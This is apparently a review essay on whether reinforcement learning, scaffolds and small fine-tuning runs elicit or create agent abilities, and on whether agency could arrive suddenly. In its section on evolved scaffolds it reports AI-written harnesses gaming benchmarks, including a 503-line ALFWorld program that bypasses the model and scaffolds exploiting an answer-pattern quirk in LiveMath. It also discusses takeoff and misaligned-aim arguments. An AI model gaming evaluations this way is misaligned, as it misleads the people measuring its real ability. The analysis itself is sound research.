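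The test was 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students. The base model solved 10.0% of them on a single attempt and the trained model solved 19.3%. A combination of the two models solved 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the gain, although only about 4% of its tokens came from the trained model.

Every combined response began with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word, with no further changes, raised its score to 13.2%, or 35% of the gain, similar to the result of the token-cue study. The later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 percentage points. The researchers tested whether these tokens helped only by making the text less random. They inserted the base model's own most likely token at the points of disagreement instead, which scored 14.7%, so most of the later benefit came from the trained model's specific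 tokens.

The researchers could not replace those choices with a simple rule either. The trained model often writes "Wait" before it checks its work, so they made the base model write "Wait" at points that seemed suitable, but its score fell to 4.5%. When the combined responses solved problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording.

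The experiment shows that the base model can carry on well from better choices, but not that it would make those choices itself in any reasonable number of attempts. The combined responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, so each contained roughly 250 borrowed choices. The base model's 96% share of the tokens therefore doesn't measure how much of the ability it already had. A weak chess player who could ask a grandmaster for one or two moves in every game would win far more often, but this would not show that the player already knew those moves.

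Repeated sampling gives more direct evidence on that point. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%, so the trained model had lost its advantage, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. But the combination of the two solved 67.5%. The trained model had evidently learned choices that remained useful in text more varied than it writes alone, so its score at 256 attempts understates what it had learned. Zhang, Lu and colleagues say their results do not establish that reinforcement learning creates new lines of reasoning, because the combination is a different system from either model and 256 attempts cannot show everything a model might write.

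### Changes inside the model

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, as it learned. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into many features, some of which people can interpret. They applied the same set of features to the model at 13 points in training so that they could follow each feature over time.

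The changes were gradual and concentrated in about ten features, mostly in the layers nearest the output. The features that grew stronger related to arithmetic symbols, breaks between steps and the marks around formulas. When the researchers artificially strengthened these features in the base model, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5% to 19%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. The share correct in any format changed much less. So a good part of the apparent gain in mathematics from this short training run came from putting answers in a format the grader accepted.

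Du and colleagues then took a related model that specialises in mathematics and found 29 grade-school problems that it got wrong before training and right afterwards. They sampled the untrained model 64 times on each problem, and it solved all 29 at least once. The result is clear for those problems, but the test was mild, because the untrained model was already right on 23.5% of attempts on average and solved 78% of the problems within eight attempts. The researchers had judged the untrained model only on the answer it gave when it always chose the most probable token, so many of the 29 were problems it often got right when sampled. They are a fair sample of what training fixes on easy tests, but they provide little evidence about tasks that a base model almost never completes.

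The same researchers found signs that longer training does more. After another 2,000 steps, the first model's accuracy, counting correct answers in any format, rose from 30% to 41%. They also identified features that seemed to take part in arithmetic reasoning. Removing these features made the model much worse at mathematics, but adding them to the base model produced only a little of the improvement. Reasoning seems to depend on a process that continues over many tokens, which researchers can't produce by strengthening a few features.

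### Evidence that training creates abilities

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that further training creates new abilities, starting from the fact that the chances of success on successive steps multiply. If a model has a 30% chance of getting each of five independent steps right, its chance of getting them all right is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If training raises the chance per step to 70%, the chance of getting all five right rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Training has only strengthened skills the model already had, but the model can now solve a kind of problem that it almost never solved before.

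The researchers tested this with four invented algebraic systems, one based on a simplified Enigma cipher machine, so that models could not have memorised the answers. They trained the models by reinforcement learning on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Of the chains that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% at least one time in eight. Their average success rate on these was about 60%. Because training included no chains, it could not have rewarded a complete solution that the base model had found by chance.

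Whether these abilities are new depends partly on how many attempts the model is allowed. A run of 128 failures shows only that the true success rate is probably below about 2.3%. A model with the 0.24% chance in the example would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts about 91% of the time, and Yue and colleagues, who took as many as 1,024 samples in some tests, would say that it already had the ability. For someone who wants an answer on the first or second try, the change from 0.24% to 17% matters a great deal, whether or not the ability counts as new. The training also made some Llama and Gemma models worse at single operations that they had previously mastered.

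A weakness of nearly all these studies is that nobody knows exactly what was in the base models' pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed this uncertainty by pretraining small models from scratch on computer-generated arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then applied reinforcement learning with problems of various lengths, and counted a solution as correct only if both its steps and its answer were right.

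On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved the models' first attempts but never increased the share of problems they solved within 128 attempts, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' findings. On longer problems, the result depended on what the models practised. Practice on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, raised success within 128 attempts both at that length and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had hardly ever solved. Practice on problems that were too easy or too hard did not produce these gains. Reinforcement learning therefore extended what the models could do only where pretraining had covered the task thinly and the practice problems were just beyond what they could reliably solve.

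In another experiment, the researchers varied how often pretraining included simple problems set in a second kind of story. When the share was zero or 0.1%, later reinforcement learning failed to make the models good at problems with that setting. When it was 1%, they learned to solve even problems of 20 operations, so a small amount of earlier exposure was enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

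These models had only 100 million parameters and did only arithmetic, so the 1% threshold may not apply to larger ones. The general pattern is easier to believe, because it explains why studies of well-covered subjects such as school mathematics keep finding elicitation, while studies of unfamiliar tasks find more than that. It also suggests how repeated elicitation could create new abilities. Training makes occasional successes common, the model then occasionally solves problems that used to be too hard, and further training can build on those successes. Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend that developers keep re-testing the model and choosing new problems that it now solves only occasionally.

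A teacher can speed up the process. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses repeated sampling to find problems near or beyond a model's limit, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. The method improved the scores of Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, both with one attempt per problem and with 256. The guidance adds information from outside the model, so by Li and Liu's standard the method plausibly creates new abilities, with the reward helping the model retain what the teacher supplied.

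Textbooks and websites contain huge numbers of worked mathematics problems, but probably far fewer complete records of someone carrying out a week-long task, with every mistake and correction included. If so, long tasks are closer to the thinly covered problems on which reinforcement learning added something new, and closing an agency overhang may require training that builds the missing skill step by step.

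### Why more attempts cannot settle it for long tasks

Most of this evidence relies on pass@k, which stops being informative for tasks with hundreds of steps. Suppose a task has 200 steps, all of which must go right, and a model has a 90% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of completing the task is 0.9²⁰⁰, or about one in 1.4 billion. The model can do every step, but a researcher would need about a billion attempts to have an even chance of seeing it complete the task. If training raised the chance per step to 99%, the model would complete the task about 13% of the time.

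With 1,000 attempts, this base model would almost certainly score zero, and so would a model that could never succeed because it lacked some essential piece of knowledge. A score of zero therefore doesn't show whether a model needs to become more reliable at things it already does or learn something new.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would ever solve with unlimited attempts. By that definition, the model with a one-in-1.4-billion chance had the ability all along, so the definition doesn't help anyone who wants the task done.

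Zhai and colleagues trained a model to answer questions that required two searches, where the second depended on what the first had found. They gave the base and trained models 64 attempts at each question. Of 100 questions, the trained model solved five that the base model never solved, and failed one that the base model solved. This suggests that training created a new ability, but even if training had made no difference, six changes would split at least this unevenly about one time in five. On mathematics problems, which the training did not include, the trained model solved three that the base model did not, and failed three that the base model solved.

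Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, also found that trained agents kept their lead over the base model as the number of attempts grew. They then measured how probable the trained agent's actions were under the base model. The probabilities of individual actions largely overlapped with those of the base model's own actions. But the small differences accumulated over a successful run, making the trained agent about 10⁹⁹ times as likely as the base model to produce that exact sequence of text.

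That number exaggerates the difference in ability, since a base model could complete the same task in countless other words. Still, it shows that a model can find each step of a run plausible and yet almost never produce the whole run. The trained agent's individual actions were also no better on average than the base model's, and it did better mostly because it recovered from errors. The 200-step example leaves out recovery, and measuring an agent's accuracy on separate steps would miss it too.

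## How far can scaffolding and a little training turn a model into an agent?

Reinforcement learning improved Zhu and colleagues' agents mostly by making them better at recovering from errors. A few lines of scaffold code can supply some of that recovery without changing the model. If that is not enough to close an agency overhang, someone has to train the model for long tasks, and the amount of training required matters.

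### One small task, step by step

Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that an agent does by typing commands into a computer. One of them asks how many tokens there are in part of a dataset, and the agent has to write the number in a file called answer.txt. A language model can't do this by itself. It has never seen the dataset, it can't run a program, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next except what someone puts in its prompt. The scaffold makes up for this by calling the model again and again in a loop:

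| Stage | What happens in this task | What the scaffold supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The scaffold sends the model the task and a few standing rules | A starting point and a description of the finished job |
| Observation | The scaffold lists the files and pastes the list into the prompt | A view of material the model has never seen |
| Plan | The model writes that it will find the right part of the data, count the tokens and save the result | A request to plan, and room to write |
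| Tool call | The model writes a command and the scaffold runs it | A way to act |
| Check | The model opens answer.txt and reads the number back | Evidence of whether the action worked |
| Memory | The scaffold adds the command and its result to the history | A record that lasts beyond one call |
| Stop | The model replies without a command and the scaffold ends the run | A rule for finishing |

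The scaffold contributes least to the plan, which the model has to supply. In the rest of the task, small faults in the loop can ruin a run. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave this task to MiniMax M2.5 in a very simple scaffold. The model explored the dataset at length and finished without writing the required file. They then made a few changes to the scaffold, such as telling the model to create the file early. This time the model found the right part of the data, computed the number, wrote it to the file and read the file back.

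The loop needs very little code. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) started from a 49-line scaffold with a few sentences of instructions and a command line as its only tool. Four models then rewrote the scaffold, and their additions show what tends to go wrong. All four limited how much command output the model received, set time limits on commands and shortened old history. Three also added a check before stopping, because the model would often put its answer in a reply that reached neither a file nor the user.

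Limiting output had the largest effect. BrowseComp-Plus, one of Xu's tests, involves searching a large collection of documents, and a broad search can print tens of millions of characters. The 49-line scaffold pasted all of this into the next request, which was then too long for the model to accept. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34% in that scaffold and 90% in the rewritten one, where it correctly answered 57 of the 65 tasks that had previously crashed because of long outputs. The model could evidently do these searches already, so a few lines of code were enough to close a real capability overhang.

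AutoGPT had most of the same parts in the spring of 2023. It prompted GPT-4 for a plan, a criticism of the plan and a command, then ran the command and stored the result. But it tended to repeat searches and rewrite plans without finishing anything. The standard version of GPT-4 could take in only about 8,000 tokens, so the prompt soon had no room for early results. GPT-4 also had to criticise its own mistakes, often with no test of the outcome.

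Current models do well in loops no more elaborate than AutoGPT's. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, solved 97.5% of 642 software tasks in a scaffold with a single command-line tool. The tasks come from public code older than the model, so it may have seen some of the solutions in training. Even so, the result suggests that AutoGPT struggled more because of its model than because of its loop.

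### Scaffolds that models write

Engineers have written most scaffolds by hand, reading through failed runs and adding a rule or a tool. Self-Harness, published in June 2026, gives this work to the same model that runs in the scaffold, and leaves the model's weights alone. The researchers divide a benchmark's tasks into a "held-in" set, whose transcripts feed the search, and a "held-out" set, whose transcripts the model never sees. They then repeat four steps:

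1. Run the model in its current scaffold on both sets of tasks.
2. Group the failed held-in runs by what the automatic grader rejected, how the agent's behaviour led to that, and what general kind of mistake it was.
3. Show the model these groups and the parts of the scaffold that it may edit, and ask for several different small edits, each aimed at one kind of mistake.
4. Test each edit on both sets. Keep it if neither score falls and at least one rises, and merge the edits that pass.

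Zhang and colleagues tried this with three models on three benchmarks. On 64 tasks from Terminal-Bench, MiniMax M2.5's score rose from 43.0% to 50.0% on the held-in set and from 40.5% to 61.9% on the held-out set. Its final scaffold contained three edits: the advice to create the required file early, a correction to image labelling, and a message after 50 tool calls telling the model to stop repeating itself and take the smallest remaining step. The largest gain was on AppWorld, where an agent runs errands across several simulated applications, and GLM-5's overall score rose from 44.4% to 85.0%.

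The held-out scores are weaker evidence than held-out scores usually are. The model never saw transcripts of those tasks, but every edit had to pass a test on them, so the search chose edits partly for their held-out scores. An edit with no real effect would pass about a quarter of the time, since each of the two scores is about as likely to rise as to fall by chance. The search also threw out any edit that lowered either score, so it is unsurprising that all nine combinations of model and benchmark improved on both sets.

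MiniMax's result also comes from a small sample of 21 held-out tasks with two attempts at each, so the jump from 40.5% to 61.9% is a change from 17 successes to 26. GLM-5's improvement on AppWorld, from 41.1% to 77.8%, is much harder to attribute to luck because it was measured on 90 held-out tasks.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) had described a related method in March, in which a separate, stronger agent writes the scaffold. This agent can search the code, scores and full transcripts of every earlier version, and in the most demanding setting it read a median of 82 files per round. In an experiment on sorting texts into categories such as criminal charges or diseases, the median scaffold scored 50.0% when the agent could read the transcripts, but only about 35% when it had just scores or scores with summaries.

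The winning scaffold in that experiment beat the best hand-made one by 7.7 percentage points on test examples that the search had not used. However, sorting texts is a weak test of agency. Terminal-Bench is a stronger one, and on it Meta-Harness produced the highest-scoring scaffold reported for the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, but critics soon questioned how such studies use the benchmark.

### What happens on new tasks

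In July, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) objected in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* that this line of work uses the same benchmark to search for a scaffold and to report its final score. They used a similar method, Agentic Harness Engineering, to evolve scaffolds on 45 Terminal-Bench tasks, then chose the best version on 10 others and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score across three models was 63.2% both before and after. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 did not change, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

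This is a reason for caution about Self-Harness and Meta-Harness, but it does not refute them, because the study tested neither. Each of the two averages also comes from only 204 attempts, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of three or four points.

Xu did find a gain of about that size. The models worked on five benchmarks at once, which presumably makes it harder for an edit to suit only one, and the search never ran the test tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 5.0 points and GLM-5.3 gained 5.3. Both ended level with Codex and Claude Code, the scaffolds that engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic built. On five further benchmarks not used in the search, GPT-5.6 Sol's average rose by 12.5 points, but nearly all of that was due to the crashes on BrowseComp-Plus. On the other four it gained 1.6 points, which could be chance. A scaffold edit seems to carry over to a new task that has the same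 obstacle.

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, took evolved scaffolds apart to see where their gains had come from. Let H₀ be the original scaffold, H₁ the evolved one, and S the score. The researchers also ran the original with as much computation as the evolved one used (H₀⁺), and the evolved one with any shortcuts they had found switched off (H₁⁻). The gain then splits exactly into three parts:

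S(H₁) − S(H₀) = [S(H₁) − S(H₁⁻)] + [S(H₀⁺) − S(H₀)] + [S(H₁⁻) − S(H₀⁺)]

In the 21 cases with a statistically significant gain, an average of 54% of the gain came from overfitting, meaning it depended on quirks of the benchmark. Extra computation would have produced another 14% without any redesign. Better design accounted for at most about a third, since the researchers may have missed some shortcuts.

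Some of the shortcuts were blatant, including one in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as cooling a tomato and putting it on a table. For a very small model, Meta-Harness produced a 503-line program that listed where each object was likely to be and followed fixed recipes. The program completed every task in the search set without ever calling the model. The scaffold therefore replaced the model, rather than letting a capable model work as it did in the BrowseComp-Plus case.

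Separate test tasks do not always expose the problem. LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics test, often includes an option stating that one of the other answers is correct but that a stronger result can be proved. In the search set, this option was right every time it appeared. Scaffolds evolved by three methods all came to rely on this pattern, and because the test set shared it, the gain seemed to carry over to new questions. One small model correctly answered all 53 test questions that included the option and 22 of the 71 that didn't.

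The gains looked sounder on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software. Ding and colleagues found little or no overfitting in most of those cases. But for two models whose entire gain came from neither a detectable shortcut nor extra computation, the evolved scaffold did worse than the original on new tasks.

### Buying more attempts

Extra computation is the simplest way to improve an agent, and it often works better than a cleverer scaffold. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared several ways of using the same amount of computation, equal to five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task. When a model picked the best of its five attempts, the average score rose from 68.2% to 72.3%. Using the benchmark's tests to pick the best attempt raised the average from 67.6% to 82.0%. When each attempt could also build on the previous one and its test result, the agents solved 87.1% of the tasks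 at least once. Evolving a scaffold did worse than these methods, both with and without the tests.

At least one of five tries succeeded on 82.0% of tasks. The figure would have been 99.6% if every task were equally hard and the tries were independent, each with a 67.6% chance of success. It was lower because failures cluster on the same hard tasks, where more tries help little. Most agents also lack tests like the benchmark's. A programmer's agent can write some of its own, but an agent organising a reunion has no such check, so the gain of about four points is probably a better guide to how much more attempts would help it.

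Spending more tokens within a single run is even less dependable. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. For the same model, scores differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, mostly within the range of chance, while the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. Some of that gap may reflect differences in how the scaffolds count tokens. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), which compares seven scaffolds on one software task, reports that one model used 139 times as many tokens in one set-up as in another. The scaffold affected token use most for the smallest model.

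The scaffold also affected what agents did when they were stuck. In Vats and Golev's tests, agents in the scaffold Goose mostly stopped, those in OpenHands more often submitted something plausible but wrong, and those in OpenCode more often ran out of time. The pattern was much the same for both models. Someone reading only the transcripts might mistake an agent's persistence, or lack of it, for a trait of the model.

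A long run is often a sign of trouble. In Dan and colleagues' comparison of scaffolds, agents wrote 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens in the median failed run as in the median successful run by the same model in the same scaffold. The agents that failed had kept going without making progress, rather than giving up too early.

Longer runs can improve results when an agent can use its early findings to decide where to look next. In *Hunt Instead of Wait*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models large databases of hospital records, company accounts and data from wearable sensors. The models had no question to answer and could explore for as long as they chose. The researchers checked each model's findings against a list of facts that the data supported. As the models used more tokens, their accuracy stayed almost flat at first and then rose steeply, with no clear ceiling. The late gains came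 from a few narrow queries that built on what the agent had already found. An evaluator who stopped these runs early would have missed most of what the models could do, so a small token limit can hide an overhang.

### Do stronger models gain less?

*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviews ways to improve a model after its main training, including tools, prompts and scaffolds. It expresses each gain as the increase in training computation that would have produced the same improvement. For most methods, this increase was more than fivefold on the tasks they suited, and for some it was more than twentyfold. These estimates predate models trained to work as agents. If training now provides the abilities that scaffolds used to add, today's stronger models should gain less from scaffolds.

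Dan and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds each, and their results seem to support this. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. But GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved nearly all the tasks in every scaffold, so no scaffold could have helped them much.

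Reporting gains as a percentage of the starting score can also make weak models look like the main beneficiaries. On Terminal-Bench, Self-Harness raised the overall score of its weakest model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, by 104%, and those of MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5 by 28% and 24%. Yet it removed nearly the same share of each model's failures, at 23%, 20% and 20%. A model that starts at 18% can double its score by solving a modest number of extra tasks, while one that starts at 60% would have to score above 100%.

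Strong models gain a lot from scaffolding when a task leaves them room to improve. Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the player has to work out. They began with a good scaffold and let the agent add its own notes, instructions and tools as it played. One tool showed what had changed between two frames of a game. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 on the benchmark's measure of efficient play, compared with 43.3 when it spent the same number of actions refining its play in a fixed scaffold. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38.2, compared with 21.1. Each agent adapted its scaffold to a single game, so these results do not show that the additions would help anywhere else. They do suggest that an agent can usefully store what it learns in its scaffold during a long and unfamiliar task.

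Rewriting a scaffold takes ability too. In Xu's experiment, the stronger model of each family gained about 5 points from doing so, GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9, and GPT-5.6 Luna made its own scaffold worse. Luna added a rule that deleted old messages. Its runs then grew longer because they lacked information they needed, but Luna treated the extra length as pointless repetition and cut the history further, eventually from 480,000 characters to 48,000. It scored 9.2 points lower than with the 49-line scaffold, whereas in Codex it scored 8.3 points higher.

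Xu's set-up is close to a test of the repeated self-improvement that *The Agency Overhang* suggested, since each model rewrote the scaffold it was running in. After five rounds, the two stronger models' scaffolds roughly matched those that engineers build. Two more rounds on a new kind of task raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on that task but lowered its average on the first five benchmarks by 2.7 points. These results show no sign of runaway improvement, although Xu reduced the number of lines a model could add in successive rounds, which would have slowed any improvement.

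Shah and Kathrotia (2026) propose in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* that on short tasks a scaffold mainly compensates for the gaps of weak models, while on long tasks it lets strong models solve problems they could not finish alone. The results on games fit this, as do the near-identical scores on software tasks that current models find easy. How much a scaffold helps therefore seems to depend less on a model's strength than on how often the model meets an obstacle the scaffold can remove.

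### Seventy-eight examples

Training is the other way to close the gap, and one result suggests that very little may be enough. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMI*, trained the open model GLM-4.5 on 78 examples of software development and research work. Its score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. When they instead trained GLM-4.5 on 10,000 examples from an existing collection for coding agents, its score rose only to 47.8%. They concluded that autonomy comes from carefully chosen demonstrations rather than a large number of them.

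There were only 78 examples, but they averaged 42,400 tokens each, or about 3.3 million in total. Each was a complete record of GPT-5 and a human collaborator working on a task until they succeeded, including the mistakes they made and corrected along the way.

GLM-4.5's developers had also done most of the work of making it an agent already. Xiao and colleagues describe it as a model designed for reasoning, coding and agentic tasks, with a 90.6% success rate at calling tools. The same 78 examples raised the score of a smaller version, GLM-4.5-Air, from 17.0% to 34.3%, still well below the larger model's score before any extra training.

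The 78 examples probably taught the model to apply its existing skills to a particular kind of work in a particular scaffold. The researchers recorded the examples in a command-line scaffold called SII CLI, whose tools the AgencyBench tasks also needed. On other benchmarks without that scaffold, the average rose only from 48.7% to 50.0%. With the scaffold, Xiao and colleagues report a rise from 43.0% to 57.2%, but those averages include AgencyBench. The seven other scores alone average 42.1% before training and 45.6% after. The scaffold therefore lowered both versions' scores on these tests, and the extra training recovered part of the loss.

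Li and Liu distinguish eliciting an ability from creating one, and this looks mostly like elicitation. A clearer test would train a model with no prior agent training on the same 78 examples, but Xiao and colleagues used them to train only two models, both from the GLM-4.5 family.

Liu and colleagues' study of databases suggests how models perform without such preparation. Among the Qwen2.5 models, which had no agent-specific training, a tenfold increase in size added less than 3% to final accuracy. Versions that accept longer texts did not reliably do better either. Two newer models, Qwen3 and Qwen3-Next, use only 3 to 4 billion parameters at a time, but they explored the hospital records and company accounts for more rounds and were more accurate on the sensor data. The researchers credit the newer models' developers for emphasizing reasoning and agent work throughout training. That explanation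 is plausible, but the generations differ in other ways, and nobody has repeated the comparison with only the agent training changed.

Adding parts to the scaffold had less consistent effects. When the researchers gave Qwen3-Next a memory that summarised its earlier work, the accuracy of its final reports on company accounts fell from 31.1% to 25.2%, though it rose slightly on the sensor data. When they made the model reason longer before each action, it took 12 steps on the accounts instead of 28, and its accuracy rose on some measures and fell on others.

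Telling the model what to look for helped much more. When the researchers turned each fact on their list into a question, the model did substantially better in most settings than when it had to decide what to investigate. It could find many of the facts once asked for them, so part of its difficulty was choosing what to pursue. An agent loop begins with an instruction, and the scaffolds researchers have tested do little to help a model that has to come up with its own.

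## Can gradual progress produce a sudden jump in agency?

Most of the scaffolds and small training runs that researchers have tested improved agents by a few points, and the largest gains usually came from removing one obstacle. This suggests agency will arrive gradually. But gradual progress can still surprise people, and "sudden" can mean three different things.

A sudden jump can mean a break in the trend. If agents' time horizon, the length of task that they complete half the time, had been doubling every six months and one new model multiplied it by fifty, that would be a discontinuity. A sudden jump can also mean that a smooth trend is very fast. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, so agents could go from an hour's work to a full day's work in that time without any break in the trend.

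A smooth trend may also cross a threshold where the consequences change abruptly. Suppose a school secretary checks every letter an agent writes for a reunion. The agent makes slightly fewer mistakes each month, until the secretary decides checking isn't worth the time and lets it send letters by itself. The agent is barely more capable than it was the month before, but it now acts without review.

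Someone watching the trend cannot see a break coming. They can see a fast trend but have little time to respond, and they can anticipate a threshold only if they know where it is. Whether a change looks like a break also depends on the scale used to measure it. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. A small step on a benchmark may be a large step in ability, or the reverse, so a claim that ability jumped is only as reliable as the measure used.

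### Reasons to expect a jump

An agent needs several parts to work at once, so one bad part can hide the quality of the others. Suppose a task needs planning, tool use and memory, and the agent has a 95% chance of managing each of the first two but only a 2% chance of managing the third. It will complete the task about 2% of the time. If its memory improves to 95% as well, the success rate rises to 86%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on BrowseComp-Plus jumped in this way once its scaffold stopped giving it too much text. Such a jump requires the other parts to be good already and the missing one to arrive more or less complete.

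Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a broader argument in *A Central AI Alignment Problem* (2022), which describes the "sharp left turn". He expects general skill to spread across many domains at about the same time, because the same habits of good reasoning work in physics, business and persuasion, and real-world feedback corrects mistakes in all of them. His main example is human evolution. Natural selection shaped human minds for survival and reproduction in small groups, and those minds later built rockets. Soares thinks no comparable feedback would correct a system's aims as its abilities spread, so methods that had made it safe in familiar domains would stop working.

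Krakovna, Varma and colleagues treated two parts of Soares's "sharp left turn" scenario as optional: that different abilities generalise at the same time, and that they do so abruptly. Abilities that generalised over several years could still outpace the methods for controlling them. Evidence of smooth progress therefore counts against an abrupt transition, but does not remove Soares's worry about what the system will aim for.

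The remaining argument is that agents will improve agents. If *A* is the level of AI ability and AI does part of the research, a simple model of progress is

dA/dt = k · Aʳ

Here *k* is a constant and *r* measures how strongly current ability speeds up further progress, after allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. Growth is exponential if *r* is one and slower if *r* is less than one. If *r* is two and ability starts out growing at 50% a year, the formula reaches infinity after two years. In reality, chips and experiments would limit growth first. Even this curve steepens without a break, so the argument gives no reason to expect a single leap unless one particular improvement is unusually large.

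### One error in a hundred

The compounding of reliability is the easiest of these arguments to put in numbers. An agent that gets each of *n* steps right with probability *p* completes the whole task with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds 90% of the time. Setting pⁿ to one half gives the length of task that the agent completes half the time:

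n₅₀ = ln(0.5) / ln(p) ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p)

This length rises from about 69 steps to about 693. Tests of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, even though the agent had gone from unreliable to fairly dependable on whole tasks.

The next table shows what happens if the error rate halves again and again.

| Errors per 100 steps | Length completed half the time | Success on a 100-step task |
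|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 steps | 0.02% |
| 4 | 17 steps | 1.7% |
| 2 | 34 steps | 13% |
| 1 | 69 steps | 37% |
| 0.5 | 138 steps | 61% |
| 0.25 | 277 steps | 78% |
| 0.125 | 554 steps | 88% |

The middle column doubles each time, so steady progress in reducing errors produces steady exponential growth in task length. The right-hand column stays near zero, climbs steeply and then levels off. Compounding therefore explains why the trend is fast and why a particular job can go from hopeless to routine within a few steps, but it does not produce a break in the trend.

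There is some evidence that long sequences are what give agents trouble. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps. But the formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that errors are independent, and that the agent cannot repair any of them.

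The result changes a great deal if the agent can repair its errors. If it makes an error with probability *e* at each step and then notices and fixes a share *c* of its errors, its rate of uncorrected errors is e(1 − c) per step. An agent that errs on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of its errors is as reliable over a long task as one that errs on 0.1% and repairs none. Repairing 99% would cut the rate by another factor of ten. The gains from fewer errors and better repair multiply, so an agent that learns to check its work could improve much faster on long tasks than its single-step scores suggest. Zhu and colleagues found that trained agents did better mainly by recovering from errors, which fits this well.

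*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) found that models became more likely to make a mistake when their input already contained their own mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it. Fixing this problem lets an agent complete longer tasks even if its first step is no more accurate.

Many failures, though, seem to depend on the task rather than on bad luck. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this across 26 models. If attempts were independent and task length alone set the odds, about 60% of the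 sets of repeated attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. An agent like this improves by mastering one kind of task after another, which would make the steep climb in the table more gradual.

### The case for continuous progress

Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, made the best-known case against a sudden jump in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an AI system that can do something extraordinary, someone will build one that does it slightly worse but already has large effects. He expressed this as a prediction that world economic output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. This is often called "slow takeoff", though growth would be much faster than the world has ever had.

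The argument depends on many people trying to build useful systems, because somebody will then probably have tried a crude version of any easy improvement with a large benefit. Christiano uses the same point against the comparison with human evolution. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a small change in that direction could bring an enormous gain. AI developers are always working to make systems more useful, so they should leave fewer such gains undiscovered.

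AutoGPT's history supports him. The agent loop arrived in 2023 as a poor product and improved as models did, rather than appearing complete in a powerful system. The two-token cue is harder to reconcile with his view, since nobody had noticed how little it took to improve Olmo-3-7B's mathematics. Even there, the model's developers had already achieved nearly the same gain through reinforcement learning, which takes more compute.

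Christiano's prediction allows for abrupt changes on a smaller scale. World output could grow smoothly while one company's model acquired a dangerous skill between two rounds of tests. Competition also closes gaps most effectively when people can see them and want to close them, and there is little customer demand for agents that are better at evading their operators.

In its *Discontinuous Progress Investigation* (2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in past technologies and measured each by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. It found ten events that were robustly worth more than a century of earlier progress on some measure, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. Nuclear weapons were among the ten, for their explosive power per unit of weight. Large jumps happen, but they are rare, and rarer than the list suggests because AI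 Impacts specifically searched for candidates.

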